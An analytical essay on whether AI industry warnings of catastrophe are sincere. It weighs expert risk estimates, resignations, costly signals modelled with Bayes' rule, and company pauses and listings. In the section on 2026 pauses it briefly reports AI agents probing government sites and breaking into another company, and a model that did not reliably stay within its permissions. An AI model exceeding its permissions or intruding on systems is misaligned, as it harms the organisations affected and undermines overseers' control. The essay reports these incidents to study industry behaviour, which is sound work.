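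A newer panel of 272 experts was more alarmed. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody took further precautions, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). But these experts specialized in AI risk, and probably chose that work because they took the danger seriously. A financial loss of more than $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe, so the result is weak evidence about extinction.

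### Warnings from before the companies existed

Alexander's second reason is strongest for Dario Amodei. Alexander cites a 62-page record of a conversation on 27 October 2013 in which Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others discussed superintelligence and how to prevent it from destroying humanity. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei feared an arms race and said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety.

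Amodei's statements from 2013 and 2017 show that he did not invent the danger to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model. But they do not explain why he spoke so much more forcefully in September 2026, two months before Anthropic's stock market listing. He could have believed in the danger for years and emphasised it more when doing so became useful.

Some of Alexander's examples of independent experts have closer ties to AI companies than he suggests. He writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, right after saying that Hinton left a job at Google. Hinton's departure still makes a commercial motive less likely. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that works on AI alignment, but he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In September he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term",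 according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

The table compares estimates from people with different ties to the industry. The estimates come from Alexander's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

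| Person | Tie to an AI company | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Heads Anthropic | 10–25% | "Doom", with no single definition |
| Evan Hubinger | Works at Anthropic | Above 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | Works at Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction |
| Marcus Williams | Works at OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
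| Geoffrey Irving | Left OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no date given |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI | About 80% | AI kills everyone |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google | About 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Yoshua Bengio | None, according to Alexander | 20% | "Doom", with no single definition |
| Yann LeCun | Runs an AI company | Below 0.01% | "Doom", with no single definition |

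The estimates refer to different outcomes and periods, so they cannot be ranked exactly. But high estimates come from people both inside and outside the companies, and the lowest comes from the head of one. Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

### People who gave up jobs and shares

Some employees risked money to speak out. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also thinks Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares when he resigned in September. Whatever they actually lost, the risk is evidence that they meant their warnings, because each had to decide before he knew the result.

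Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, doubts that Coxon lost much, since he could probably find another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. But a new salary might not make up for shares in a company that was about to go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Coxon also became famous, and one of his posts had 24.1 million views within two days (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team's chips would make AI faster and cheaper, attracted much less attention.

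Resignations show what the people who resign believe, but the executives who stay may think differently. Coxon offers some evidence about those executives, writing that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who soften their language in public admit to fear in private. Outsiders cannot check those conversations, but Coxon was accusing the companies of recklessness and could easily have hurt them further by calling the executives' fears fake.

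Palisade Research, a non-profit that largely agrees with Coxon, has released 12 of 22 filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that people from safety teams are over-represented. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work reduced the danger. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

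### Why critics doubt the companies

Many critics ask why anyone who thought AI might end humanity would run a company that builds it. David Sacks and JD Vance raise this objection in Erickson's *The Resurgent Doomers*, a conservative podcast. Amodei and others answer that rivals would build it anyway, perhaps with less care. But Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much the danger is a coordination problem, and says each could simply stop.

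Critics can also point to Anthropic's own plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's prospectus (the document a company publishes before selling shares) that its core business plan was to use AI to build better AI. Amodei wants a speed limit on this kind of self-improvement, but the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at it. Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

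Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it removed that commitment and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company's leaders might drop such a promise because they never believed in the danger and the promise had become bad for business, or because they did believe in it but had decided that pausing alone would only hand the lead to somebody less careful. The change is therefore better evidence of how far to trust a voluntary promise than of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

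The third reason for doubt is Anthropic's stock market listing. The Dossier calls the companies' version of the warning commercially useful for promoting the listing, which it predicted would value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

The warnings appear not to have raised Anthropic's valuation. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that shareholders were discussing $2 trillion in mid-August, before the September warnings, and that expectations later fell to about $1.3 trillion. The newspaper attributes the fall to slower sales growth, which may have hidden any benefit from the warnings. OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 is harder to reconcile with the theory. Altman said the reason was questions about safety, according to Kommersant's *Politico*, although a company may have other reasons to postpone a listing.

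Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing's risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). This is weak evidence that Anthropic believes the warning, because disclosing a risk helps to protect a company if shareholders later sue. The warning is also an odd way to attract investors. Mowshowitz thinks the company mentioned extinction only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal business. If the danger attracted investors, Anthropic would have had good reason to emphasize it in the filing.

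### How much an act reveals about belief

People can easily warn of a catastrophe they don't believe in. A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice someone without the belief would be unlikely to make, so it is stronger evidence of belief than a warning. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much stronger that evidence can be.

Suppose that every executive is either a believer or an opportunist who warns only for gain. If p is the probability that a particular executive is a believer, b the share of believers who would do something, and o the share of opportunists who would do it, then the probability after seeing the executive do it is

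pb / (pb + (1 − p)o)

Take even odds, so p = 0.5. If 90% of believers and 60% of opportunists would give a warning, hearing one raises the probability of belief to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%

If 20% of believers and 2% of opportunists would give up a large sum of money, seeing someone do so raises it to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91%

All these percentages are invented. The table applies the formula to more cases, including an executive whom the observer distrusts from the start.

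| What the executive does | Believers who would | Opportunists who would | Probability of belief, from 50% | Probability of belief, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a warning | 90% | 60% | 60% | 27% |
| Gives up a large sum | 20% | 2% | 91% | 71% |
| Does not give up a large sum | 80% | 98% | 45% | 17% |
| Pauses training after a public accident | 80% | 60% | 57% | 25% |

Giving up the money is strong evidence that someone believes their own warning, because believers are ten times as likely as non-believers to do it. That ratio matters more than the amount given up. Most people in both groups would keep the money, so keeping it is only weak evidence of disbelief.

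The same reasoning applies to executives who warn about AI and go on building it. If most believers would continue because they feared their rivals, continuing is weak evidence about whether an executive believes the warnings. If 80% of believers but only 2% of opportunists would stop, continuing would lower the probability of sincere belief from 50% to about 17%. People who find the companies' behaviour damning and people who excuse it often assume different percentages.

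Ordinary people also keep using a technology they say they fear. In October 2025, 53% of American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). This doesn't show that their fear is insincere, since one person who gives up a chatbot changes almost nothing. The heads of leading AI companies have less of an excuse because they can change a good deal.

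### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI did hold back some of its work in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it stopped more of its training, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

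OpenAI probably lost money and time through these decisions, but an opportunist might have made most of them. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company, and senators from both parties were asking questions. A business that expects lawsuits has good reason to pause and fix its security, whatever it thinks about extinction. Few corporate customers would want a model that exceeds its permissions, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been ordinary quality control.

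The pauses are therefore closer to the last row of the table than to the second. They may all have had the same cause, so each one should not count as fresh evidence. A long pause that nobody had demanded, during which rivals took the company's customers, would be much more revealing.

Anthropic's treatment of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, comes somewhat closer. The company limited the release and says this may have cost it revenue in the short term, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. The amount is unknown, and the claim is Anthropic's own. Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors. But careful companies may attract some customers, which would offset part of the cost of their precautions.

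### Sincere people with something to gain

Many executives who warn of catastrophe are probably both believers and opportunists. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Canada's parliament that people in the industry think somebody else will build the technology if they don't, and that they also want to make a lot of money (openparliament.ca). He said some would even welcome the replacement of humanity by AI.

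Motivated reasoning is the habit of finding good arguments for a conclusion one already wants. It is unlikely to produce the belief that AI could kill everyone, because few people want that to be true. It could more easily lead an executive to believe that the world is safer if his own company develops advanced AI first, because he would profit from that. He can still hold both beliefs sincerely.

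Employees can reason the same way. Nanda's reason for staying at Google DeepMind may be correct, but someone in his position could also lose a salary and a career by deciding that his work did not help. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects many safety-minded employees to become very rich as their companies list on the stock market. Friends and colleagues can reinforce this reasoning. *What just happened?*, an essay about people who work on AI risk, criticises many of them for accepting arguments about how to make powerful AI go well but almost never objecting when others misused them. It says they were reluctant to criticise AI companies until recently.

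People within a company disagree, so asking what the company believes can also be misleading. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race". OpenAI was already divided in 2017, when Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed that AI companies form a coalition to avoid an arms race. By Hedley's account in the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

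A company's actions can therefore differ from its leader's beliefs. A chief executive who dismisses the risk of extinction might pause training to keep employees who fear it. Anthropic told investors that employees who joined because of its safety mission could lose trust in its management if they thought the company was falling short of that mission. A chief executive who fears extinction might keep racing because investors and colleagues want the company to.

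### Why Karpf believes the insiders are sincere but not right

Karpf thinks the employees who warned of catastrophe in September believe what they say, and he rejects the idea that the warnings are only marketing. He adds that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it.

Karpf's reason is that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, an online community that tries to improve its members' thinking and has discussed AI risk for years. He thinks they have talked one another into an extreme position and compares their movement to Scientology. Their careers, fortunes and relationships depend on the community, so they would risk losing them if they left.

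The useful part of this argument is that a hundred people's agreement that AI is dangerous counts for much less if they learned it from the same few writers than if they worked it out separately. A costly act, such as giving up $2 million, does not solve this problem, because it can show that a person believes something but not that the person had good reasons to.

Yet Karpf exaggerates how many of the worried people belong to one community. Many of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey had hardly thought about superhuman machines, and their median estimate was the same as that of the other respondents. Hinton and Bengio made their names in mainstream science. A belief that spreads through a close community may still be true, so someone has to examine the arguments for it.

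Critics who examine the predictions find gaps. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that predictions of extinction are too vague to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one of the more specific scenarios, in which an AI system creates a deadly virus. Each step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions, and he thinks failure is more likely. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a clever enough system could trick people into doing the laboratory work. Knowing whether either side is sincere doesn't help to settle this disagreement.

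### What sincerity cannot settle

Both sides tend to overestimate how much motives reveal about a rule's effects. Even if Alexander is right that the warnings are sincere, the resulting rules may protect incumbents, just as sincere Baptists helped the bootleggers. A licence that small developers cannot afford keeps them out of the market whether its proposer feared extinction or wanted less competition.

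Sincere belief could make concentration more likely. An opportunist will stop supporting a rule once it is no longer profitable, but someone who thinks humanity's survival depends on the rule may accept almost any loss of competition, including a market with a single company. Karpf says each of the leading executives has convinced himself that the fate of humanity depends on his company being first. Anyone who believes this has a powerful reason to reject limits on his own company, even if he supports them for others.

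Proof that an executive was insincere would not show that AI was safe. Kinzinger, for instance, suspects the executives' motives but still wants national rules. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the writer Cal Newport treats the sincerity of the companies' employees as part of the problem. He does not believe in superintelligence, but he wants the government to restrain the companies because their employees seem willing to risk a disaster to build it.

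Karpf also wants slower development, though he doubts the warnings of extinction. He would rely on local campaigns against data centres and on a change in the balance of power after a financial crash, because he trusts neither the companies nor the Trump administration to regulate AI well.

Sincerity matters most when a government has to decide whether to accept a company's voluntary promise. An opportunist will break the promise once keeping it becomes expensive, but a believer may also break it if he comes to think that keeping it would help a more dangerous rival. The effectiveness of an outside audit with legal penalties depends much less on which of the two is in charge.
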